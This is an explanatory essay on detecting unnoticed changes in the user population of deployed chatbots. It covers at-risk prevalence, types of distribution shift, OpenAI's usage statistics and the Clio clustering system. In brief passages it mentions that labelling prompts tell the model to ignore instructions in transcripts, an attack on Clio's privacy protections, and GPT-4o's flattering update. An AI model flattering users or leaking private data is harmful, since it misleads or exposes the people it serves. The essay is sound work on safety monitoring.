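# Detecting unnoticed changes in who uses a deployed AI model

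## What a change of users is, and why it can pass unnoticed

The user population of an AI model is everyone who sends it requests in a given period, including automated accounts. It can change a great deal after release while the model stays the same. For example, schoolchildren may start using a chatbot whose first users were programmers, or a fraud ring may find a use for it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male and that the gender gap has since narrowed dramatically. Developers test a model and set its protections with their current or expected users in mind, so a change of users alone can create a safety problem.

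To notice such a change, an operator compares current traffic with a baseline, meaning an earlier period or sample. This is hard when the growing group is very small. Suppose that people at risk, who show signs of suicidal thinking or a similar crisis, account for 200 of every 100,000 conversations on a chatbot, and for 1,000 a year later. The group's prevalence, meaning its share of conversations or users, has risen from 0.2% to 1%. The fivefold rise is hypothetical, but the starting point is realistic. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Counted by messages, the estimate was 0.05%, even with implicit indicators included, so a prevalence means little without its unit.

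### Traffic as a mixture of groups

Let *x* stand for a conversation and *g* for a group of users. The traffic as a whole is a weighted mixture:

$$P(x)=\sum_{g}\text{share}(g)\,P(x\mid g)$$

Here share(*g*) is the fraction of traffic from group *g*, and P(*x* | *g*) is the probability that a conversation from that group is *x*. *WILDS* (2020) uses the same construction in a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on real-world changes in their inputs. Its groups include hospitals, countries and individual product reviewers.

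Two different things can move P(*x*). A composition change alters the shares. A behaviour change alters P(*x* | *g*): the same users ask for different things, or ask in a different way. With 0 for the baseline and 1 for the current period, the total change splits exactly into the two:

$$P_1(x)-P_0(x)=\sum_g\big[\text{share}_1(g)-\text{share}_0(g)\big]P_0(x\mid g)+\sum_g \text{share}_1(g)\big[P_1(x\mid g)-P_0(x\mid g)\big]$$

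The first sum is composition and the second is behaviour. (One could also weight the first sum by the new behaviour and the second by the old shares, and when both things change at once the split then comes out a little differently.)

An operator who sees only the overall prevalence of at-risk conversations cannot tell a change in who the users are from a change in how they behave. Suppose adults write 95% of the conversations and teenagers 5%, and 0.1% of the adults' conversations are at-risk, compared with 2.1% of the teenagers'. Overall prevalence is then 0.2%. If the teenagers' share grows to 45% and nobody behaves differently, prevalence rises to 1%. It also rises to 1% if the shares stay the same and both rates increase fivefold, perhaps after a frightening event in the news. The first change calls for protections suited to teenagers, while the second may pass in a month.

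Use of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, changed between April and September 2024, mostly because the mix of users changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users over that period, alongside a random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day from the whole service. In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users' habits barely changed, and where they did, as in the complexity of messages, the population as a whole changed about three times as much. Among light users, those who started later already behaved in line with the overall trend. This is one product over six months, and the balance may differ elsewhere, but only records of individuals over time could have shown whether people were changing their habits or the mix of users was changing.

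The split also depends on how the groups are defined. If "people at risk" is a group, a long-standing user's crisis counts as a change in composition, even though nobody new has arrived. Defining groups by something fixed, such as date of first use, avoids this. Because shares are measured by traffic, a group's share also grows when its members write more often.

*WILDS* distinguishes a change in the proportions of groups already present, called subpopulation shift, from the arrival of groups that were absent from the training data. It notes that the distinction is less clear when a group was already present at a very low frequency. I expect many changes that matter for safety to be hard to classify for this reason, since a large service probably has a few users in crisis, and a few abusers, from the start.

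### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe the same events in a vocabulary built around classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns a label or a score to a conversation, for instance "at risk" or "not at risk". Let *x* again be the conversation and *y* its correct label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models students' learning, gives compact definitions of three kinds of shift, to which chatbot examples are easy to add:

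- **Covariate shift:** P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. More students bring essays on Sylvia Plath to the chatbot. Suicide comes up more often, but the right label for an essay question is what it always was.
- **Label shift:** P(*y*) changes while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. More people in crisis arrive, and they write just as people in crisis wrote before.
- **Concept shift**, or concept drift: P(*y* | *x*) changes while P(*x*) stays the same. A phrase that was a joke among gamers becomes a code for self-harm, so the same words now deserve a different label.

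If only the share of at-risk conversations changes, the running example is a case of label shift, which *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) also calls "prevalence shift". The survey notes that during a pandemic the same symptoms become stronger evidence of the disease. The same is true of chat messages. Suppose a certain sentence is 20 times as common in at-risk conversations as in others. If 200 in every 100,000 conversations are at-risk, a conversation containing that sentence has about a 4% chance of being one of them. If 1,000 in every 100,000 are, the chance is about 17%. A classifier whose scores were right for the old population now underestimates the risk, even though at-risk people write exactly as before.

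*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common a class is, calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any such method and reports no known method designed to counter it.

A real change of users rarely fits only one definition. If the new users in crisis are fourteen and the earlier ones were thirty, they will write differently, so P(*x* | *y*) changes as well as P(*y*). An operator also can't always tell which kind of shift is happening. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, the data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. More talk of suicide could mean more people in crisis or more people writing essays on Sylvia Plath, and somebody has to read and label a sample of the new conversations to find out.

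This limits what measurements of prompts alone can show. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) treat changing prompts as covariate shift and measure them in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their main measure, MAUVE, compares two sets of texts through embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and a score nearer 0 means a larger difference. Random samples of the collection scored 0.96 against each other on average. The average was 0.54 for prompts from earlier and later periods, 0.61 for groups that differed in when they joined and how much they wrote, and 0.05 for different regions. I suspect the regional score exaggerates the difference. Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English, but their sample prompt from Paris is in French, so language may explain part of the score.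 All these scores measure changes in P(*x*) and don't show whether more of the users are at risk.

### Safeguards and rare cases

A safeguard is a rule, classifier or trained behaviour meant to prevent harm, for example through a refusal, a block or a referral to a crisis line. Many safeguards act when a classifier's score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more true cases but also more non-cases. Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

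A classifier's sensitivity and specificity can both be high while most of its flags are wrong, because at-risk conversations are so rare. If 200 of 100,000 conversations are at-risk, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 180 of them, along with 998 of the others. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

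The false flags also make a rise in at-risk conversations look smaller than it is. When these conversations increase fivefold to 1,000, the same classifier flags 900 of them and 990 others, so total flags rise by only 60%, from 1,178 to 1,890.

### Why no event marks the change

Averages hide small groups even more thoroughly. Suppose 20% of at-risk conversations get a bad answer, against 1% of all others.

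| Per 100,000 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Bad answers to at-risk users | 40 | 200 |
| Bad answers to everyone else | 998 | 990 |
| Overall rate of bad answers | 1.04% | 1.19% |

A dashboard of overall quality shows the last row. The overall rate rises by the change in the group's share (0.8 percentage points) times the gap between the two error rates (19 percentage points), or about 0.15 percentage points. An ordinary improvement to the model can offset a rise that small. If the developer meanwhile cuts the error rate for everyone else from 1% to 0.8%, the overall rate falls to 0.99%. The dashboard then shows an improvement, even though bad answers to people at risk rose fivefold that year.

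In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the statistician Yao Xie (2026) argues that evaluation before release is not enough, because prompts and user populations change afterwards, and lists subgroup-specific error rates among the things to monitor. Monitoring these rates is worth doing, but it would not raise an alarm here by itself, because the at-risk group's error rate is 20% both before and after the change. Only the size of the group has changed, so the operator has to track that too.

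Slow growth makes a change of users harder to notice. If the rise in at-risk conversations is spread evenly over a year, they grow by about 3% a week, from 200 to 206 in the first week. Chance alone makes a count of 200 vary by about 14 in either direction, so an operator who only compares each week with the one before may never notice the change. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and growth on that scale can change who the users are without an abrupt shift on any particular day.

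Accounts don't reveal the change either, because they hold little reliable information about the person. The age groups in OpenAI's published usage statistics are self-reported. Seegmiller and Preum observe that deployed models often run without persistent accounts. Even inside Microsoft, with access to logins and cookies, Hicke and Tomlinson had no label for a user's first conversation, so they excluded everyone who had appeared in the first three months of 2024 and assumed that most of the remaining users were new.

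OpenAI has described a change in the use of ChatGPT that it was late to recognise. On April 25, 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. Its test results had generally looked good, and the small number of users in the trial seemed to like the new version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, lists as one of the biggest lessons fully recognising how people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year before. The episode began with a change in the model, and OpenAI did not separate new users from existing users with a new habit, so it is weak evidence about changes in who was using ChatGPT. It is better evidence that a company with access to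 the traffic can still miss what is in it.

### Who is in a position to notice

The model's developer has the most traffic. For its own chat product, it holds the conversations and account information, subject to its privacy rules. It knows less about traffic through its API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, because the people behind those requests are another firm's customers. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that these firms attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, made by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) an email address or username. *How to incorporate a safety identifier* allows a session code for people who are not logged in, so someone who returns in a new session may look like a new user. The identifier lets OpenAI link one person's requests, but it doesn't show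 the person's age or state of mind. Without it, the developer may be unable to single out an individual user. OpenAI warns that if a firm using its cybersecurity models sends no identifiers, suspicious traffic may lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access temporarily.

A company that builds on the API may know things about its users that the model's provider doesn't, such as their ages or employers, and it knows whether it advertised in a new country last month. But it sees only its own traffic. If it has 5,000 conversations a week, it would expect ten at-risk ones at the old rate, which is a small baseline. It also can't check whether the same change is happening in other companies' products.

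Outside researchers often have to work from public collections. WildChat's makers offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. Researchers who use WildChat commonly treat a hashed internet address as a stand-in for a person, which can count someone with two devices as two users and a household as one. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most closely resemble Bing Copilot's most active ones. They also found huge spikes in volume in the later months, driven by prompts with identical templates that look like automated use. These spikes made that change in the user population easy to see. Seegmiller and Preum's data end before those months, but their scores still come from people who sought out a free research interface, and newcomers to a mass-market app may be quite unlike them.

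## How the users of ChatGPT have changed, and who the figures leave out

OpenAI Signals, a series of statistics on how individuals use ChatGPT, is the best public record of a changing user population. It continues a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI published the first release in February 2026 and version 3.0 on October 26. The series covers every month from July 2024 to September 2026. For each month, OpenAI samples a million messages, each a single request typed by a user, from people who say they are at least 18. A language model sorts the messages by topic and by whether they concern work.

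OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) presents the results as charts. The figures below come from the spreadsheets behind those charts, as the journalist Luis Rijo (2026) reported them in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
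| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

These changes are too large to be due to chance. In a random sample of a million, a share near 50% is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points. The names and ages cover only part of the sample, and OpenAI adds some random noise to protect privacy, but neither adds nearly enough error to produce a shift of nine or ten points. The changes in names and ages suggest a change in who sends the requests, while the fall in work use could come from either new users or existing users changing their habits.

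An age group's share of messages can fall even as the group sends more of them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the number of messages from every age group increased. If total requests grew fourfold between July 2024 and September 2026, users aged 18 to 24 would send about three times as many requests as before, and users aged 65 and over twelve times as many.

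Global figures also average over very different countries. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of all messages sent by people over 35 rose by about five percentage points in a year. In France and Czechia it rose by more than ten, while some Southeast Asian countries, such as Singapore, showed the opposite pattern. An operator with a single global baseline would miss a country whose mix of users is changing twice as fast as the average.

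### Shares of requests and shares of users

A group's share of users can differ from its share of requests, in which heavy users count for more. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 study, reports that among users with classifiable names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Thrive Agency, a marketing firm that tabulated an earlier release of Signals, puts their share of messages that July at 49.8%. If both figures are right, users with feminine names sent about 8% fewer messages each, on average, than users with masculine names.

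Newcomers also take longer to show up in counts of requests than in counts of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If newcomers are 10% of users and everyone else sends one and a half times as many requests, newcomers make up only about 7% of requests. That share would keep growing for months after they had all joined, as they began to send more requests.

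OpenAI counts users, not requests, in most of its figures on language and region. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Weekly users grew fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that rank lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. OpenAI reported that adoption was already growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest in May 2025.

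These are growth rates, and a country with few users can have a high rate without adding many people. The pattern is also not confined to poorer countries. In OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person, the Dominican Republic and Haiti each rose nine places in the first quarter of 2026, but Japan rose eight and Austria four.

### Why two releases don't make one series

Adding new figures to the end of the old series would be misleading here. The first release used 100,000 messages a month. Version 3.0 raised the sample from 300,000 to a million and restated the earlier months, so the new series does not line up exactly with the old one, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. Thrive Agency's table of the earlier release puts feminine names at 53.5% of messages in March 2026, while version 3.0 puts them at 51.8% for September.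 The apparent decline may be only the result of the revision.

Work use is even harder to compare. Non-work requests were above 70% by June 2025 in the 2025 study, but 67.8% more than a year later in version 3.0. The difference may be partly due to how OpenAI sampled messages. For the study, it chose conversations at random and took one message from each. For Signals, it samples directly from all messages, according to its *Download data and methodology*, so a long conversation is more likely to appear. The categories also affect the figures. Thrive Agency reports that work made up only about 18 to 20% of messages in the year to March 2026, in a breakdown that counted schoolwork separately.

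The age figures also change with the school year. In Thrive Agency's table, the share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 36.1% in April 2025 to 31.2% in August, then rose to 33.3% in November. A safety team that compared April with August would have seen this group's share drop by about five points, but part of that drop reversed when term began. The comparison of July 2024 with September 2026 also mixes seasons, but this probably has little effect, since the figures for July and September 2025 were almost identical.

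### How the proxies err

Each figure about the users relies on a proxy, which for age is what the user declared. OpenAI drops people who gave no age, according to the documentation for the first release. A fifteen-year-old who enters a false birth year counts as an adult, most likely one aged 18 to 24. If more teenagers began to declare their real age, they would leave the sample, and the share of the youngest adults would fall even if adults' use stayed the same. Predicting age from behaviour might catch some false declarations, but the published age groups use only what people reported.

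OpenAI infers gender from first names, and classifies a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. This avoids many wrong guesses but leaves out people with names like Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. An account with an invented name may be unclassifiable or put in the wrong group. OpenAI describes the category as "not self-identified gender".

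The global gender figure also depends on where ChatGPT is growing. OpenAI found that feminine names lead by a wide margin in Brazil, Colombia and Poland, and masculine names in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. If use grew faster in Pakistan than in Brazil, the global share of feminine names would fall even if neither country's gender mix changed.

Location comes from the internet address attached to each request. OpenAI warns that this is approximate and may be wrong for mobile networks and for VPNs, which route traffic through another place. A few such errors hardly affect a study of economic adoption, but abusers have more reason than most people to hide their location, so a fraud ring in one country could look like ordinary growth in another.

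A user's main language is the one they use in the most messages. Someone who writes 40% of their messages in Kazakh, 35% in Russian and the rest in English counts as a Kazakh-language user. A nurse in Manila who speaks Tagalog at home but writes to ChatGPT in English counts as an English-language user. The share of non-English users therefore probably understates how many people write to ChatGPT in a second language, which matters if people describe distress differently in a language they learned at school.

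### Estimates from outside OpenAI

Outside estimates agree with OpenAI on how many people use ChatGPT, but less closely on who those people are. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion monthly app users in May 2026, up 62% in a year, according to a BTW Media report based on a Reuters story. OpenAI also said in August that more than 1 billion people used ChatGPT.

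The growth rate sets a minimum on the share of users who were new. Because the app grew 62%, at least 38% of its users in May 2026 had not been among its monthly users a year before, and the true figure is higher if anyone had left. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had 56 million monthly users after growing roughly 640%, so at least 86% of them were new. A safety team at a company growing that fast can hardly treat last year's users as a guide to this year's, though the estimates don't show how the newcomers differ.

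An outside estimate of the gender split among ChatGPT's users differs from OpenAI's. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, put the audience of ChatGPT's site at 53.4% male, according to The Digital Elevator, a marketing firm that lists the figure beside traffic for January 2026. In the earlier release of Signals, people with feminine names sent 52.2% of messages that month. Both could be right, because Similarweb's figure describes visitors to the website, while Signals counts messages and includes people who use only the phone app. The website's visitors also include people without accounts and people on business plans, whom Signals leaves out. In both sources, people aged 25 to 34 are the largest age group. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* also uses Similarweb's traffic data, so it isn't an independent check on Similarweb's figures.

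One chatbot's trend is a poor guide to another's. Hicke and Tomlinson found that text generation gained share on Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. On ChatGPT, however, writing lost share over a longer period. The periods and categories differ, but an operator that used ChatGPT's trend as its baseline might look for change in the wrong direction.

### Who the figures leave out

Signals leaves out many of the people a safety team most needs to count. OpenAI's methodology for the first release excludes users who declare an age under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and messages from enterprise accounts. The passage that Rijo quotes from the version 3.0 documentation lists deleted accounts, training opt-outs and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as exclusions. It doesn't mention bans, but OpenAI's June 2026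 analysis of new accounts did exclude banned users.

Leaving out minors could hide an entire rise from 200 to 1,000 at-risk conversations per 100,000. If all 800 additional conversations came from teenagers who gave their real age, a sample of adults would still contain about 200 per 100,000 (0.2%). The sample would include only those teenagers who lied about their age, and it would count them as adults.

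Removing banned accounts makes the count of abusive accounts depend on how well OpenAI catches them. Suppose abusive accounts double from 100 to 200 in every 100,000, while the share that OpenAI bans before it draws the sample rises from 50% to 75%. Fifty abusive accounts remain in both periods, so the figures show no change. If OpenAI banned slightly more than 75%, the figures would show a decline even though abusive accounts had doubled.

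Deleted conversations are probably not a random selection either. People have more reason to delete a message about suicide, or a question about how to track a former partner, than a request for a recipe. The effect of training opt-outs is harder to guess, because some users who opt out may have something to hide and many may simply value their privacy.

Leaving some users out of the figures can also make use appear to change when it hasn't. Programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of requests, but OpenAI writes that Codex is probably drawing technical work towards coding agents. Some of the people who used to make these requests may still use OpenAI's models every day, outside the sample. The same could be true of people who use ChatGPT for work, if employers bought enterprise accounts for staff who had used personal ones. A safety team that relied on Signals might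 conclude that programmers, including the few who write malicious software, needed less of its attention.

The figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT without logging in. United Nations University lists them among the groups excluded from the 2025 study, and Signals excludes them because it covers only users who have an account with a declared age.

Even the people who remain in the sample are hard to tell apart, because its categories are too broad for safety work. "Self-expression" combines greetings, role-play and talk about relationships, and "practical guidance" combines health questions with tutoring and how-to advice. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking, which would be about 500 messages in a monthly sample of a million. If that number rose fivefold to 2,500, or 0.25% of the sample, a published topic's share would change by at most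 0.2 percentage points.

A separate category for such messages would help, but not in every country. Rijo notes that OpenAI withholds any figure that represents 100 or fewer requests. A country with 5% of the traffic would have about 25 at-risk messages in the sample before the rise and 125 after it, so OpenAI would publish that country's figure only after most of the increase had happened.

These limits are consistent with the purpose of Signals, which OpenAI built to inform economic policy and decisions about training and jobs. OpenAI presents the exclusion of minors and of people who opted out as protection for those users. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) offers version 3.0 to researchers who study AI and labour, with data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. For that purpose, leaving out banned accounts does little harm and may remove some automated traffic.

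OpenAI may well hold better data for safety purposes. It presumably keeps some record of the accounts it bans and the ages that minors declare. It also estimated, in a separate analysis, how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it can estimate the size of a small at-risk group when it tries to.

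## Turning conversations into categories and counts

To compare this month's conversations with last month's, an operator must first reduce each one to a few values it can count. Those values can come from account and request records, from a language model that answers set questions about each conversation, or from software that groups similar conversations without a preset list of categories. OpenAI's published figures combine the first two, and Anthropic's use all three.

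### Account and request metadata

Metadata are what a service records about a request without reading it, such as the time, the country and the subscription plan, along with anything the account holder has declared. They take little space to store and exist for every request, so an operator can count all of its traffic instead of a sample. But no metadata field shows that a user is in crisis, so metadata help most when combined with a label taken from the text. For example, OpenAI publishes each age group's share of messages within each topic. The same kind of table could show that at-risk conversations were growing only among free accounts in one country.

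Even a simple count can change for reasons unrelated to the users. OpenAI's logging system changed during the period that Signals covers, so OpenAI weights the sampled messages to give each day its true share of the month. Counts also depend on when conversations are sampled. Early editions of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, each drew on a seven-day sample, but Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling in the June edition. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax-related requests were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a one-week sample from mid-April would have overstated users' usual interest in tax.

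Cleaning the data can remove the users a safety team is looking for. In their study of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped any hashed internet address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations, because several people probably shared it. The rule removed 3,099 addresses, about 0.2% of the total, and with them about 21% of the conversations. That was reasonable for studying individual habits, but a safety team that copied the rule would discard many of the addresses most likely to belong to automated accounts or a fraud ring.

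### Fixed labels from a language model

To use fixed labels, an operator writes a question with a closed list of answers, has a language model answer it for each conversation, and counts the answers. For OpenAI's Signals, the model reads a user's latest message and the messages before it. The topic prompt offers 24 narrow topics, including "other" and "unclear", and OpenAI merges these topics into seven broad ones. The prompts tell the model to ignore instructions in the transcript, which might otherwise change the label. OpenAI reused these prompts unchanged from its 2025 study, which makes the labels easier to compare over time.

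A label doesn't always measure what its name suggests. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether Bing Copilot's users had completed their tasks. On a test sample, two human annotators agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Their kappa, a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was 0.25, and the model agreed with them about as poorly. Many WildChat conversations that the model marked "incomplete" contained no task. In some, the user had written only "Hi". More "incomplete" labels could therefore reflect more small talk rather than more failures. Before an operator counts at-risk conversations, it should check that two trained reviewers usually agree on which conversations are at-risk.

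Rare groups also need large samples. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains only about 20 at-risk ones. Pinterest had a similar problem measuring what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its solution, which uses an existing risk model to choose what to label. Items with high risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, and each sampled item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be picked as another counts a tenth as much.

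Using a risk score to choose items raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. The score affects only the sampling, so the estimate stays correct on average even if the score gets worse, as long as every item has some chance of selection. In a simulation of a badly degraded score, the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence, but the confidence intervals became 63% wider. An operator could use the same method for conversations. But if the risk model gave low scores to a new group of at-risk users, few of them would enter the sample and each would carry a large weight, so the estimate would vary widely from day to day.

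A fixed list also goes out of date. In the January edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures that it produces by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the use is for work, education or personal purposes. By June it had added a classifier that sorts each conversation's output into more than 30 types, because Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that chat transcripts did not fully capture.

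### How Clio groups conversations

Clustering needs no list of categories. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude. It takes a sample of conversations through five steps:

1. Facet extraction. A facet is one attribute of a conversation. A program computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences.
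2. Embedding. Another model turns each answer into 768 numbers, so that similar answers lie close together. Because Clio embeds the summary and not the conversation itself, the question determines which conversations end up as neighbours. An essay on Sylvia Plath and a message from someone in crisis may share many words, but summaries of the two requests should differ.
3. Clustering by *k*-means. This algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until the groups settle. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the dataset. It keeps the exact values secret, because they could reveal how much coordinated activity would escape notice as a separate cluster.
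4. Description. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones from outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart.
5. Hierarchy. Clio embeds the names and descriptions and sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse.

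Analysts can then colour a map of the clusters by size, growth rate or other facets. Clio has several layers of privacy protection, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output.

### Accuracy, cost and rare behaviour

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, which Claude had written on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Clio formed its own small clusters, but the researchers supplied the 20 topics, so Clio only had to assign each cluster to one of them. The result shows that the summaries and clusters keep different topics apart, but not that Clio would have come up with the same topics. When Clio built the hierarchy unaided, most of the categories were sensible, but it put many chats about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot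 technology issues".

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues suggest this was because Claude's evasiveness affected both Clio's processing and the quality of the test chats, and because some topics overlapped. The 84% figure is probably the better guide for a safety team. But the topics in both sets averaged about 5% of the chats, which is 25 times the share of at-risk conversations in the running example. Neither test shows how well Clio handles a group as small as the at-risk one.

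The researchers also reviewed 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was omitting some requests from a long conversation, although the model usually kept the more harmful ones. Such an omission could matter when a teenager spends an hour on homework and mentions suicide near the end.

At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, of which facet extraction accounts for $45. At that rate, a million conversations would cost less than $500. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens (word fragments), so the long agent sessions that have since become common would cost more.

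Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it only finds patterns that many conversations share. Their cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations. At that size, the 200 at-risk conversations in a run of 100,000 could fill two clusters, and 1,000 could fill ten. A run of 10,000 would include only 20 at first, and Clio would probably put these in larger clusters about grief, insomnia or exam stress. The same could happen in the larger run if people in crisis asked for very different things.

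Screening the conversations before clustering them would help. Clio can check every conversation against a yes-or-no question and cluster only those that pass, as Anthropic did with conversations about US politics before the 2024 election. But the operator has to know in advance what to screen for, which loses part of the advantage of clustering.

Before Clio, others had clustered conversations by their embeddings and used a language model to describe each group. According to *Urania* (2025), Clio's main change was to summarise each conversation before clustering. *Urania* presents a similar pipeline with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. Anthropic now uses clusters of requests to track activity by hour and day. It found, for example, that people ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average.

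### Why an operator needs both labels and clusters

Fixed labels let an operator compare counts from month to month, as long as the question, the list of answers and the labelling model stay the same. But they are poor at revealing new kinds of use. If people start using a chatbot to rehearse conversations with a dead parent, a fixed classifier might file these under "role-play" or "relationships", and neither count would look unusual.

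Clustering could put those conversations in their own named group, but the next month's clusters may not match. Suppose a cluster called "seek support for exam anxiety" has 400 conversations in May. In June, Clio might split the same kind of conversation between "manage study stress" and "cope with fear of failure", with 250 in each. An analyst who looked for the old name would find nothing, and one who matched it to the more similar new cluster would see a fall of 38%, although the total had risen to 500. The split can happen without any change in the users, simply because the sample, *k* or the wording from the model that names the clusters is different. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so the size of one cluster is not a reliable measure of prevalence.

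One remedy is to keep May's cluster centres and assign each June conversation to the nearest one. This keeps the categories the same from month to month, but it forces new kinds of conversation into old clusters, so the operator should also track how far conversations lie from their nearest centre. Another is to cluster both months together and measure each month's share of every cluster. This makes the two months comparable, but adding July means clustering all three months again.

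A more practical method is to use clusters to discover groups and fixed labels to count them. When an analyst finds a cluster that matters, the operator writes a definition and a labelling question for it, and checks the labels against human judgment. The operator then applies the question to new traffic and to stored samples from earlier months. Without the earlier samples, the operator couldn't tell whether the group was growing or had been there all along.

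### Correcting a count for classifier error

An operator that knows how often its classifier raises false flags and misses true cases can work back from the flagged share to the true prevalence, written here as π. The flagged share is the sum of the true cases that the classifier catches and the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{flagged share}=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

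Collecting the terms that contain π gives:

$$\text{flagged share}=(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for π then gives the correction:

$$\pi=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for labels assigned by language models. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

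In the running example, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the correction recovers the fivefold increase from flagged shares of 1.178% and 1.89%:

$$\frac{0.01178+0.99-1}{0.90+0.99-1}=0.2\%\qquad\qquad\frac{0.0189+0.99-1}{0.90+0.99-1}=1\%$$

Only 15% of the first period's flags are correct, compared with 48% in the second.

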